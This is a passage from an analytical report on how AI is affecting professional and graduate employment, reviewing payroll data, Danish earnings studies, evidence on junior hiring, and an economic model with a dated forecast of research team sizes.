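There is much less evidence on lawyers, bankers and consultants, and American payroll data count them within very large groups. Professional and business services, which include law firms, accountants, engineers and consultancies but also office cleaners and waste collectors, employed 22.59 million people in November 2026, 197,000 (0.9 per cent) more than a year earlier. Financial activities lost 103,000 jobs, or 1.1 per cent, but that group includes estate agents and mortgage lenders. Wolf Street describes mortgage lending as "totally crushed" from 2022 onwards, a decline that had nothing to do with AI. If AI replaced a tenth of all corporate lawyers, these totals would hardly change.

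The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) projected that employment would grow by 5.2 per cent for lawyers and 1.2 per cent for paralegals, who do much of the routine document work, by 2033. The Bureau's newer *Employment Projections* (2026) shows employment in professional, scientific and technical services growing by 8.6 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5 per cent for the whole economy.

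These numbers are an uncertain guide for anyone choosing a career. The Bureau assumes full employment and technological progress at its historical pace. AI clearly might advance much faster than that, and the Bureau concedes that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology does.

Employers' announcements are a poor substitute for measured outcomes. He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. The dismissals are evidence of how much its managers wanted people to use AI, but not of how many engineers the firm needed afterwards. At the software company they studied, output hardly changed when the company announced its target of doubling output, and reached the target only in the tenth month. A bank that announces fewer analyst posts because of AI may similarly be describing a hope, or using AI to justify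 cuts it would have made anyway.

### AI use and earnings in Denmark

The best evidence on whether AI has changed professionals' pay comes from Denmark, where employers can hire and fire people about as easily as in the United States. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots save time on at least some tasks, including lawyers, accountants, financial advisers, software developers, journalists and teachers. The study linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

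Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. They also found no significant effect among people who used chatbots every day, or in any of the 11 occupations they studied. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or dismiss more people than other workplaces.

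The technology had nevertheless spread quickly. About 43 per cent of employers encouraged chatbots and only 6 per cent banned them. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, provide their own or offer training, 41 per cent of workers had tried one on the job and 7 per cent used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93 per cent of workers had tried one, 28 per cent used one daily and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day.

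Eighty-five per cent of users put the time they saved into other tasks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. About 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI's output or making sure that people used it properly, and 26 per cent involved building it into the workplace. Teachers, for example, now spend time detecting AI-generated homework, and a tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots.

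Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few switched to affect the average. This doesn't show how much chatbots helped them, because people who switch successfully may differ from those who stay.

These results are more reassuring about chatbots in 2024 than about AI agents in 2026. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saved at 3 per cent. Even if buyers had wanted no extra work, that saving could have reduced employment by only about 3 per cent, and such a small change would be unlikely to show up clearly in pay. The records also end in December 2024, before companies began to hand whole programming tasks to agents. Comparing users with non-users can also miss effects that hit both groups, for example if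 cheap AI translations lowered what every translator could charge.

### Why faster work has not meant fewer jobs

AI saves far more than 3 per cent of the time on some software tasks, but checking the work uses up part of that saving. At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Engineers also sometimes have to help co-workers who have used AI to produce incomplete programs, according to Scientific American.

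Medicine and law have an additional obstacle: somebody has to take responsibility. In Garicano's economic model, the number of jobs depends on whether AI is autonomous, meaning that it can finish a piece of work without a human doing anything. If AI is autonomous and computing power is so plentiful that there are no longer enough worthwhile problems to use it on, everybody who knows less than the AI loses their job. The people who know more stay on to handle the cases it can't solve, but their number shrinks as AI improves. This result is very close to the claim that a few top experts will be enough.

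If every piece of work still requires a person's judgement, signature or hands, there is no unemployment in the model, however capable AI becomes. Pay differences also narrow, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has an excellent, almost free assistant. Garicano places radiology in this category because real patients vary more than test images do and hospitals need someone who is liable for mistakes. Langlotz makes a related point in Knowable Magazine, that even an AI that is more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes a person would not, so a radiologist has to look for rare errors among many correct answers.

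Organisations also take time to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than how fast its capabilities improve. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. On this view, professional employment should change gradually even if AI improves very fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise says that in the past employers needed time to work out how to use even rapidly advancing technologies.

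Kapoor and colleagues think that these obstacles can change and that not all of them should remain. They ask how regulators could make drug testing faster, and criticise bans on legal advice from AI. Such bans protect lawyers' jobs, but legislatures could repeal them.

Some obstacles are already weakening. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less often and approved more changes without comment. Developers later had to reverse about the same proportion of changes as before. That is a crude test of quality, but it suggests the company had little reason to return to more human review. Across GitHub, AI agents took part in one in three pull requests by October 2026, up from fewer than one in ten a year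 before, so adoption can be very quick where no law or licence prevents it. Human review has protected developers' jobs so far, but that protection is probably less durable than the protection doctors get from their legal liability.

### Where demand looks elastic

The ideal way to judge whether demand for a profession's work is elastic is to see how buyers respond when AI lowers its price. So far, only software comes close to allowing this.

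| Profession | Output per person | Total output | Headcount | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Up, by 30% in releases and 180% in commits | Up, but no extra use of new apps | Up as a share of Americans, 2021–2025 | Slightly up |
| Radiologists | Unclear | Demand exceeds capacity | Up | At a record level |
| Lawyers, accountants and consultants | No good measure | No good measure | Broad sector up 0.9% in a year | No effect of chatbots on Danish lawyers and accountants by 2024 |
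| Finance | No good measure | No good measure | Broad sector down 1.1% in a year | No effect of chatbots on Danish financial advisers by 2024 |

Demand for developers' work looks fairly elastic. If companies had wanted only a fixed amount of software, a 30 per cent rise in releases per person would have removed nearly a quarter of the jobs, and listings would not have grown while agents were spreading. Besides cheaper code, the growth also reflects companies hiring people to build AI into their existing work. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent of the increase in listings in the year to May 2026. That demand could fade once the systems are in place. Consumer apps look like a much less promising source of work for developers, because people have limited time to spend on their phones.

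The strong demand for radiologists comes mostly from illness and age, and would exist without AI. It could keep them employed for decades, but it can't be used to estimate ε. Law probably has the largest unmet demand of the professions in the table, since many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer. Cheaper advice would reach them only if the law allowed firms to sell it and competition brought prices down. Large companies may not want much more legal work, if Fortune is right that most of the demand for legal memos was already being met.

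Clerical work is the clearest case of weak demand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, or 4 per cent, partly because of AI. Exposure to AI alone does not explain the contrast with software. TechInformed notes that the Bureau rates both customer service representatives and web developers as very highly exposed, yet expects jobs to fall by 5 per cent in customer service and grow by nearly 4 per cent in web development. When AI makes it cheaper to answer customers' questions, a company doesn't get many more of them, but it can usually find more improvements to make to its website.

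## Whether AI is reducing the hiring of new graduates

AI could shrink a profession without anyone in it losing their job. If people stay in a profession for 40 years, employers hire 2.5 per cent of its headcount each year to replace retirees. If hiring then falls by a fifth, the profession shrinks by only 0.5 per cent in the first year and takes 40 years to shrink by a fifth. The steady overall employment of software developers therefore does not rule out a sharp fall in the hiring of new ones.

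### Why beginners might be affected first

Most of what new graduates know is codified knowledge, which AI is good at learning. Experienced professionals also have tacit knowledge, such as which client will object to a clause or which part of a program tends to break. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more valuable. Employers used to hire juniors largely for tasks that follow a set process and are easy to check, and AI may now be taking over those tasks. Economists call it seniority-biased change when a technology raises demand for experienced workers relative to beginners.

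Employers also tend to find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone, since they pay no severance and lose no one who knows the business. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, note that firms may respond to a new technology by hiring less before they lay anyone off. But a hiring slowdown hurts beginners whatever its cause, because they have no job to hold on to, so a bad year for graduates is weak evidence of AI's effect. A better test is whether young people do worse in occupations that AI can affect than in others, and whether older workers in the affected occupations avoid the same decline.

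### The evidence from payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at American companies. Their main sample follows a fixed set of these companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

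Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the exposure scores from "GPTs are GPTs" to divide occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. They compared employment in these groups separately for each age range. They also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot Claude, which distinguish people who hand a task over to the AI from people who use it as an aid. They summarise the results as six facts.

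1. AI has not caused widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Their employment is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of people their age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
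3. The gap is growing. By the same measure it was 15 per cent in July 2025.
4. The cause is mainly less hiring. The rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.
5. Young people's employment has declined where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it as an aid, employment is flat or rising.
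6. Base pay has hardly responded. However, the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are also the most exposed.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives about 0.81, so employment in the exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

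Nearly half of the 19 per cent gap is growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that young people lost 19 per cent of their jobs. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement*, also warn that displaced workers who move into less exposed occupations make the gap look larger. The exposed occupations employed about 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample in 2022. If five of those 57 had worked in the less exposed occupations instead, and the total number of young people working had stayed the same, exposed employment would have fallen by 9 per cent, other employment would have risen by 12 per cent, and the gap would have been 18 per cent. In fact, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 1.9 per cent while it grew in every older group, so young people did lose ground, but by much less than the 19 per cent gap suggests.

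The strongest reason to think AI is involved comes from data on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations one standard deviation apart in how often people hand over tasks to Claude. In the occupations where people did this more, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25, about 4 points lower at 26 to 30, and almost the same among people over 40. A general slump in office work would probably not produce this pattern.

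They also tested the idea about codified and tacit knowledge directly. They scored each occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the formal education it requires, and its tacit knowledge mainly by the required work experience and on-the-job training. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, while the employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is no longer statistically significant when comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates, so it may only reflect weak hiring of educated people in general. The result for experienced workers holds in the same comparison.

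So far, employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen among beginners but held up among workers over 35, most of whom are average members of their profession. The claim that a few top experts will be enough implies that demand will fall for everyone else, regardless of experience. If AI had already made average professionals unnecessary, employment should have fallen somewhat among these older workers too, although employers may simply be slower to dismiss people than to stop hiring.

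### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. The main difficulty is that occupations exposed to AI employ many more graduates than unexposed ones, so anything else that hurt young graduates would also look like an effect of AI. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. It uses a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

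| Age | No controls | Occupations with similar shares of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the two figures for the youngest group are statistically significant, and the 9.1 only barely. In the sample that starts in 2021, controlling for education also reduces the gap, from 19 points to 6, which is no longer significant. The larger figure is better if graduates are losing ground because AI can apply what universities teach, since controlling for education then removes part of AI's effect. The smaller figure is better if the cause is something else, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic.

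Some of the decline also predates generative AI. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office workers could work from home. For young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022. The other 17 were lost over more than three years afterwards, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

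The companies in the ADP sample may not be typical either, since few of them are small. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, it was only 2 points and could easily have been zero. The two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. The gap is therefore probably real in white-collar industries, but it would be wrong to extend it to the whole economy.

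Government payroll data support the general pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, groups workers by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The fall in hiring began immediately, which casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because few employers can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months. Employers might have hired less because they expected AI to change their work, but other causes seem more likely for the first year.

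#### Interest rates and remote work

Iscenko and Curto Millet proposed that the cause was rising interest rates, which began to climb in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage companies from expanding, so they need fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates are generally not the ones most exposed to AI. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for this sensitivity in the revised study, the gap for the youngest workers stayed at 18 points in the sample that begins in 2018.

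This reply weakens the interest-rate explanation but doesn't refute it. The measure of sensitivity is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. It also doesn't account for age. According to Meng and Chen, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in the government data to monetary policy.

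In the same reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that at least part of the decline before 2024 had causes other than AI. When they compared young workers within the same firm, which removes anything that affected the whole firm's hiring, the decline became significant only in 2024. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the August revision, they add that these within-firm estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up.

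Remote work is another possible explanation, because new recruits learn less when their colleagues are at home, and AI can often help with jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the ADP data and still found a gap of 15 points. They suspect that the results differ because the data sources do, but the disagreement is unresolved.

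#### Firms that adopt AI

Comparisons between occupations can't show whether the employers who cut junior hiring are the ones using AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job advertisements to study firms that adopted generative AI in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), and found that junior hiring slowed within firms, as Meng and Chen report. This is closer to what we would expect if AI were the cause, but companies choose whether to adopt it. A company that wants to cut costs might buy AI and freeze hiring at the same time, even if AI replaced no one.

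Danish data provide evidence against AI as the cause. Young workers in exposed jobs have lost ground in Denmark too, but Meng and Chen cite 2026 results from Humlum and Vestergaard showing that the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI. In the ADP data, the decline among the most exposed young workers is steepest, at about 19 per cent, in the American states where people use Claude most, and smallest in the states where they use it least. But states differ in many other ways, such as how many technology companies they have. The Danish comparison of individual workplaces is therefore a more direct test, although its records end in 2024.

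AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, especially since 2024, but by less than 19 per cent. The age pattern and the continued widening of the gap are hard to explain without AI, but the education result and the early start of the decline suggest that a large part of it had other causes.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If employers were hiring far fewer graduates, one might expect graduate unemployment to surge. Fairlie and Wu looked for a surge in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers for people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree. Comparing the same season matters because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August, when new graduates start looking for work.

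Fairlie and Wu found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent college graduates. The rate was 7.3 per cent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 per cent in 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It also did not rise significantly relative to the rate for older graduates or for people of the same age without a degree. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but haven't started looking. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu had thought that 2026 might be the first year in which companies used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

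This is good evidence against a wave of jobless graduates but much weaker evidence against the payroll study, because graduates who can't get the job they trained for usually take another one. The payroll data show employment moving from exposed to less exposed occupations with little change in the total, which would barely affect the unemployment rate.

Studies that find no effect can also be too imprecise to rule out a large one. Meng and Chen calculated how large an effect on employment some well-known studies of this kind could have missed. American workers report that each hour they spend using AI saves them about 0.36 hours. If every hour saved led to an hour less employment, the loss would be about 0.36 hours per hour of AI use. Meng and Chen reanalysed a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using data on workers aged 18 to 64, and found that the data could rule out only losses above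 0.39 hours. The comparison would therefore have found no clear effect even if employers had turned all the time saved into job cuts. The calculation depends on several assumptions, including that AI affects employment in the same way in every occupation. It is a reason to treat such findings as uninformative, but it is not evidence that the cuts happened.

Broader statistics show a difficult market that has recently improved a little. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year. The rate had risen from 3.6 per cent in March 2019 to 5.6 per cent in March 2026. These figures are lower than Fairlie and Wu's partly because they cover people aged 22 to 27 and the whole year. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*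 (2026) reports that unemployment in June was 5.7 per cent among recent graduates, compared with 4.1 per cent among all workers. It also cites a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter in which 47 per cent of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

AI may not be the cause of the rise in recent graduates' unemployment. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that recent graduates already had higher unemployment than other workers before the pandemic. Their employment rate is normally well above that of all workers, and this lead peaked at 12.1 percentage points in summer 2021. It shrank by 0.6 points before ChatGPT's release and by another point in the year after. The decline therefore began without generative AI, though it sped up once ChatGPT was available.

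*Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, compares recent graduates with other young people. Unemployment rose by 4 percentage points from its post-pandemic low among teenagers aged 15 to 18, and by 1.5 points among recent graduates. Employment also fell more among young people without a degree, whose jobs are less exposed to AI. Something other than AI must therefore be hurting young workers in general. But this doesn't explain why young people in exposed occupations have done worse than others their age, so AI could still be adding to a problem that began for other reasons.

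### Worse jobs instead of no job

Underemployment may be a better sign of trouble than unemployment. The New York Fed counts graduates as underemployed if they work in an occupation that doesn't normally require a bachelor's degree, and 42.5 per cent of recent graduates did so in the third quarter of 2026. The share rose slightly even as unemployment fell. However, such jobs can be well paid, and some graduates use them to gain experience before they move on. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) also finds only a slight increase in underemployment over three years and notes that the occupations young graduates tend to enter have been growing.

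These averages combine subjects that AI affects very differently. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) separates them, using Americans' graduation records linked to their later earnings. It scores each college major by the jobs its graduates used to take and how exposed those jobs' tasks are to AI, then sorts the majors into ten groups. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed, and nursing and education are among the least. Because the records cover graduates in any job, they include computer science graduates who end up serving coffee, whom a study of programmers would miss.

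After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the majors most exposed to AI became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job just after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that this loss is about as large as that from graduating into a major recession. About half of it came from lower earnings within the industries that normally hire these graduates, and the rest from graduates moving into lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail.

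These results are compatible with Fairlie and Wu's. If the most exposed majors produce about a tenth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment lowers overall graduate employment by only half a point, which a household survey could easily miss. Graduates who take jobs in shops also don't count as unemployed.

Most of the affected graduates seem to be recovering slowly. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) reports that the differences shrink with time since graduation and that graduates have been changing jobs more often, presumably to escape a poor first job. The most exposed graduates had still not caught up when the data ended. Hill thinks AI is increasingly likely to be part of the cause, but notes that the most exposed group's earnings were already weakening before ChatGPT. Technology companies, which usually recruit from several of the same majors,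 were already cutting back after the pandemic hiring boom.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The evidence so far concerns people in their twenties, but slow hiring eventually affects the size of the whole white-collar workforce. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

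*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. The actual total is about 31.9 million, 4.5 per cent below the expected 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Jobs lost since that date therefore make up less than half of the shortfall. The report attributes the missing jobs to hires that employers never made, which fits the payroll evidence.

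It is less clear whether AI is responsible. The size of the shortfall depends on assuming that a pre-pandemic trend would have continued, and the report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of it. The report's more specific evidence is that, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is a small shift. If an industry's entry-level share had averaged 20 per cent, for example, it would now be between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent.

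### People with advanced degrees

Very little of this evidence is about people with advanced degrees. Fairlie and Wu deliberately excluded them, and Orr and colleagues studied bachelor's graduates. The New York Fed's figures include everyone aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, but few people have a PhD by 27. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classified workers by age and occupation, not degree, and hardly anyone aged 22 to 25 has finished training as a researcher or a doctor.

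New PhDs usually enter the job market in their late twenties or early thirties. The ADP data show small and mostly uncertain gaps at those ages, but most people of 30 have already worked for several years. Suppose new PhDs were 2 per cent of the workers aged 26 to 34 in exposed occupations. If employers hired half as many of them, employment in the whole group would fall by only 1 per cent. A crisis for new PhDs could therefore go unnoticed in these data, and detecting one would require records of the jobs they get.

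The closest evidence on highly trained graduates comes from occupations in which more than 70 per cent of workers have a college degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in these occupations had declined overall, with little difference between those more and less exposed to AI. In occupations with few graduates, the gap was clear and extended to workers up to the age of 30. Much of the headline gap between more and less exposed occupations may therefore come from exposed jobs that don't require a degree, such as bank tellers and file clerks, or from comparing graduate jobs with non-graduate ones. The decline in graduate jobs could mean that AI affects nearly all of them in ways that exposure scores don't capture, but it could equally come from a slump in professional hiring that has little to do with AI.

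The explanation based on codified and tacit knowledge makes no simple prediction about PhDs either. They have more formal education than almost anyone, which should make them vulnerable, but they have also had several years of supervised practice in which they learn which results to distrust and when to abandon an experiment. If the explanation is right, new PhDs who have run a difficult project from start to finish should do better than those who have mostly applied standard methods to other people's data. Employers may find it hard to tell the two groups apart.

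Professions also differ in their exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the jobs that people can do from home but that have relatively low exposure, while software development is among the most exposed. A fall in the hiring of junior programmers is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to new lawyers, and a worse one for laboratory scientists, because AI can't carry out their experiments without equipment.

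## How AI changes the size of a research team

Most young researchers work in a team under a principal investigator (PI), so the number of research jobs depends largely on how many people each PI hires. Predictions differ on how AI will affect this hiring. Lemire expects professors to give their research plans to AI instead of to students, but Hall built a laboratory around AI agents and then took on more people. Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, has a model in which the same team can first grow and then shrink as AI improves.

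### A model of one laboratory

Fourie divides research into judgement and execution. The leader supplies the judgement, C, and has only so much of it. The rest of the team supplies the execution, X, such as experiments and code. The laboratory's output is

Y = C^(1 − β) · X^β.

When the leader stays the same, one per cent more execution raises output by β per cent, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.6, doubling the execution raises output by only about 52 per cent, because one person now has to direct twice as much work. If β were 0.8, the gain would be 74 per cent.

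A share h of execution tasks, most clearly physical work, will always need a person. AI takes over the other tasks, starting with the easiest, so the automated share s rises from 0 towards 1 − h. As in the general headcount formula, a unit of execution costs c = 1 − s(1 − r).

The laboratory buys execution until another unit would cost more than the output it adds. When execution gets cheaper, the laboratory buys more, in proportion to c^(−1/(1 − β)). People do the share 1 − s of this work, so the number of team members, as a multiple of the number before AI, is

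L = (1 − s) · c^(−1/(1 − β)).

This is the general headcount formula with ε equal to 1/(1 − β), which is 2.5 when β is 0.6.

Fourie's main theorem is that team size has at most one peak as AI improves. A team may grow and then shrink, or only grow, or only shrink, but it can't recover once it has started to shrink. To see why, suppose that s increases slightly. Whether L goes up or down depends on the sign of

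β − r − β(1 − r)s.

This expression gets smaller as s grows, so it can turn from positive to negative only once. It equals zero at

s* = (β − r) / (β(1 − r)),

which is the automated share at the peak. If r is larger than β, the expression is negative from the outset and the team never grows, because AI is too expensive for the extra research to make up for the lost tasks.

The table uses β = 0.6, r = 0.1 and h = 0, which describes a field where AI can eventually do all the execution. Each figure is a multiple of the level without AI.

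| Automated share (s) | Team members | Spending on execution | Team members with a fixed grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.926 (peak) | 6.5 | 14.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 27.8 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 31.6 | 0 |

The team grows until AI does about 93 per cent of the work. It then shrinks as AI takes over the remaining 7 per cent, until only the leader is left.

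This outcome changes if even a small share of the tasks, h, always needs a person. If h is one per cent, the team still peaks at 6.5 times its original size but then settles at 2.5 times. If h is 20 per cent, s can never exceed 0.8, so the team grows to 4.8 times its original size without reaching the peak. With these values of β and r, a field shrinks at some point only if h is below 1 − s*, or 7.4 per cent. In most laboratory science, h is probably well above that.

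### Where the money comes from

At the peak of this growth, the laboratory spends 14.7 times as much on execution as it did before AI. It can do so because in the model every additional unit of output is worth the same, so lower costs always justify spending more. A company that profits from its research might increase its spending like this for a while, but a professor with a five-year grant can't.

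Suppose instead that the grant is fixed. The laboratory can then buy 1/c times as much execution as before, and the number of team members is

L = (1 − s)/c.

This is the general headcount formula with ε = 1. The team therefore shrinks from the start, as in the last column of the table, even though the laboratory does more research.

With the same leader, AI and tasks, automating 90 per cent of the work therefore makes the team either six times as large or half as large, depending on the funding assumption. Fourie's model can't represent a laboratory with inelastic demand, since any β between 0 and 1 makes ε greater than 1.

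Most laboratories are somewhere between these extremes, because PIs can apply for more grants. To keep all its members, a laboratory would need a budget 1.1 times as large at s = 0.5, 1.9 times as large at s = 0.9 and nearly 11 times as large at s = 0.99. Moderate growth in funding could thus protect research jobs through most of the automation, but not the last few per cent. Total research funding is limited, so one PI can win extra money more easily than all PIs can together.

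The assumption of unlimited funding is unrealistic when AI is very cheap. Stuff's figures for Analemma's machine-written papers suggested an r of about 0.001. With β still at 0.6, the team would peak at nearly 6,000 times its original size, when AI does 99.93 per cent of the work. No funder would pay for a team that large, and no leader could supervise it. The formula is therefore more believable for modest changes in cost than for the very large ones that interest people who think a few experts will be enough.

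The theorem also assumes that AI's price stays the same while its abilities improve. Fourie acknowledges that if the price drops sharply, team size could have more than one peak, so a team that had begun to shrink might grow again.

### A dated forecast

Fourie predicts that 2027 will be the last year in which research teams grow in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, or 2028 if AI adoption takes a realistic amount of time. Few people who make predictions about research jobs say, as Fourie does here, when they would admit to being wrong.

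To choose the fields, Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts from 30 fields by how much physical work the research involved. The scores run from zero in these two fields to above 0.9 in organic chemistry. With β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, five other fields fall below the 7.4 per cent threshold: computer science applications, geometry and topology, statistics and probability, political science, and statistical physics. Fourie expects their teams to peak early too, but has set a formal test only for the two fields that scored zero.

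The dates come from the AI evaluator METR, which measures AI's time horizon, meaning how long a person would need for the software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. Fourie assumes that if the horizon is a hours and the median research task takes m hours, AI can do a share a/(a + m) of the tasks. If the median task takes eight hours, an eight-hour horizon covers half the tasks, and the peak at 93 per cent requires a horizon of 100 hours.

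Because β, r and m are uncertain, Fourie ran 20,000 simulations with different values. If researchers adopted AI as soon as it could do the work, the median date for the peak would be early 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from mid-2026 to early 2028. A delay of six months to two years would move the median to mid-2028 and the interval to 2027–2029.

This forecast depends on nearly complete adoption. If researchers never hand over more than 80 per cent of the tasks that AI could do, the chance of a peak is only 11 per cent. It is 42 per cent if they stop at 90 per cent, and 79 per cent if they stop at 95 per cent. Researchers who insist on doing a tenth of this work themselves, out of caution or because they enjoy it, could keep their teams growing if there is money for growth.

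Fourie plans to check the forecast in the first half of 2030, using papers up to the end of 2029. He or she will first check whether researchers have automated enough of their work for the test to apply. A peak counts only if the average number of authors per paper stays below its maximum for four quarters in a row, by more than chance would explain. If researchers have automated enough and there is no peak, Fourie will regard the model and its supporting assumptions as jointly refuted.

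The speed the forecast implies is hard to believe. In the simulations, AI's time horizon typically doubles every 121 days. At that pace, AI would go from doing half the tasks to doing 93 per cent in a little over 14 months, and reach 99 per cent a year later. With β = 0.6, a team would grow from 2.2 to 6.5 times its original size and then shrink to 2.5 times, all in less time than a PhD takes. A PI who believed this would be reluctant to promise a student five years of funding while the team was growing. Teams might therefore grow much less than the forecast implies and still shrink afterwards.

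Pure mathematics may also be a poor fit for the model. A few equals often write a paper together, rather than a leader with assistants. And using a score for physical work assumes that AI will eventually do every kind of thinking. If a tenth of team members' work in algebra needed a person for some other reason, such as explaining a proof well enough for others to build on it, the benchmark model would predict no peak.

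### Adoption before 2026

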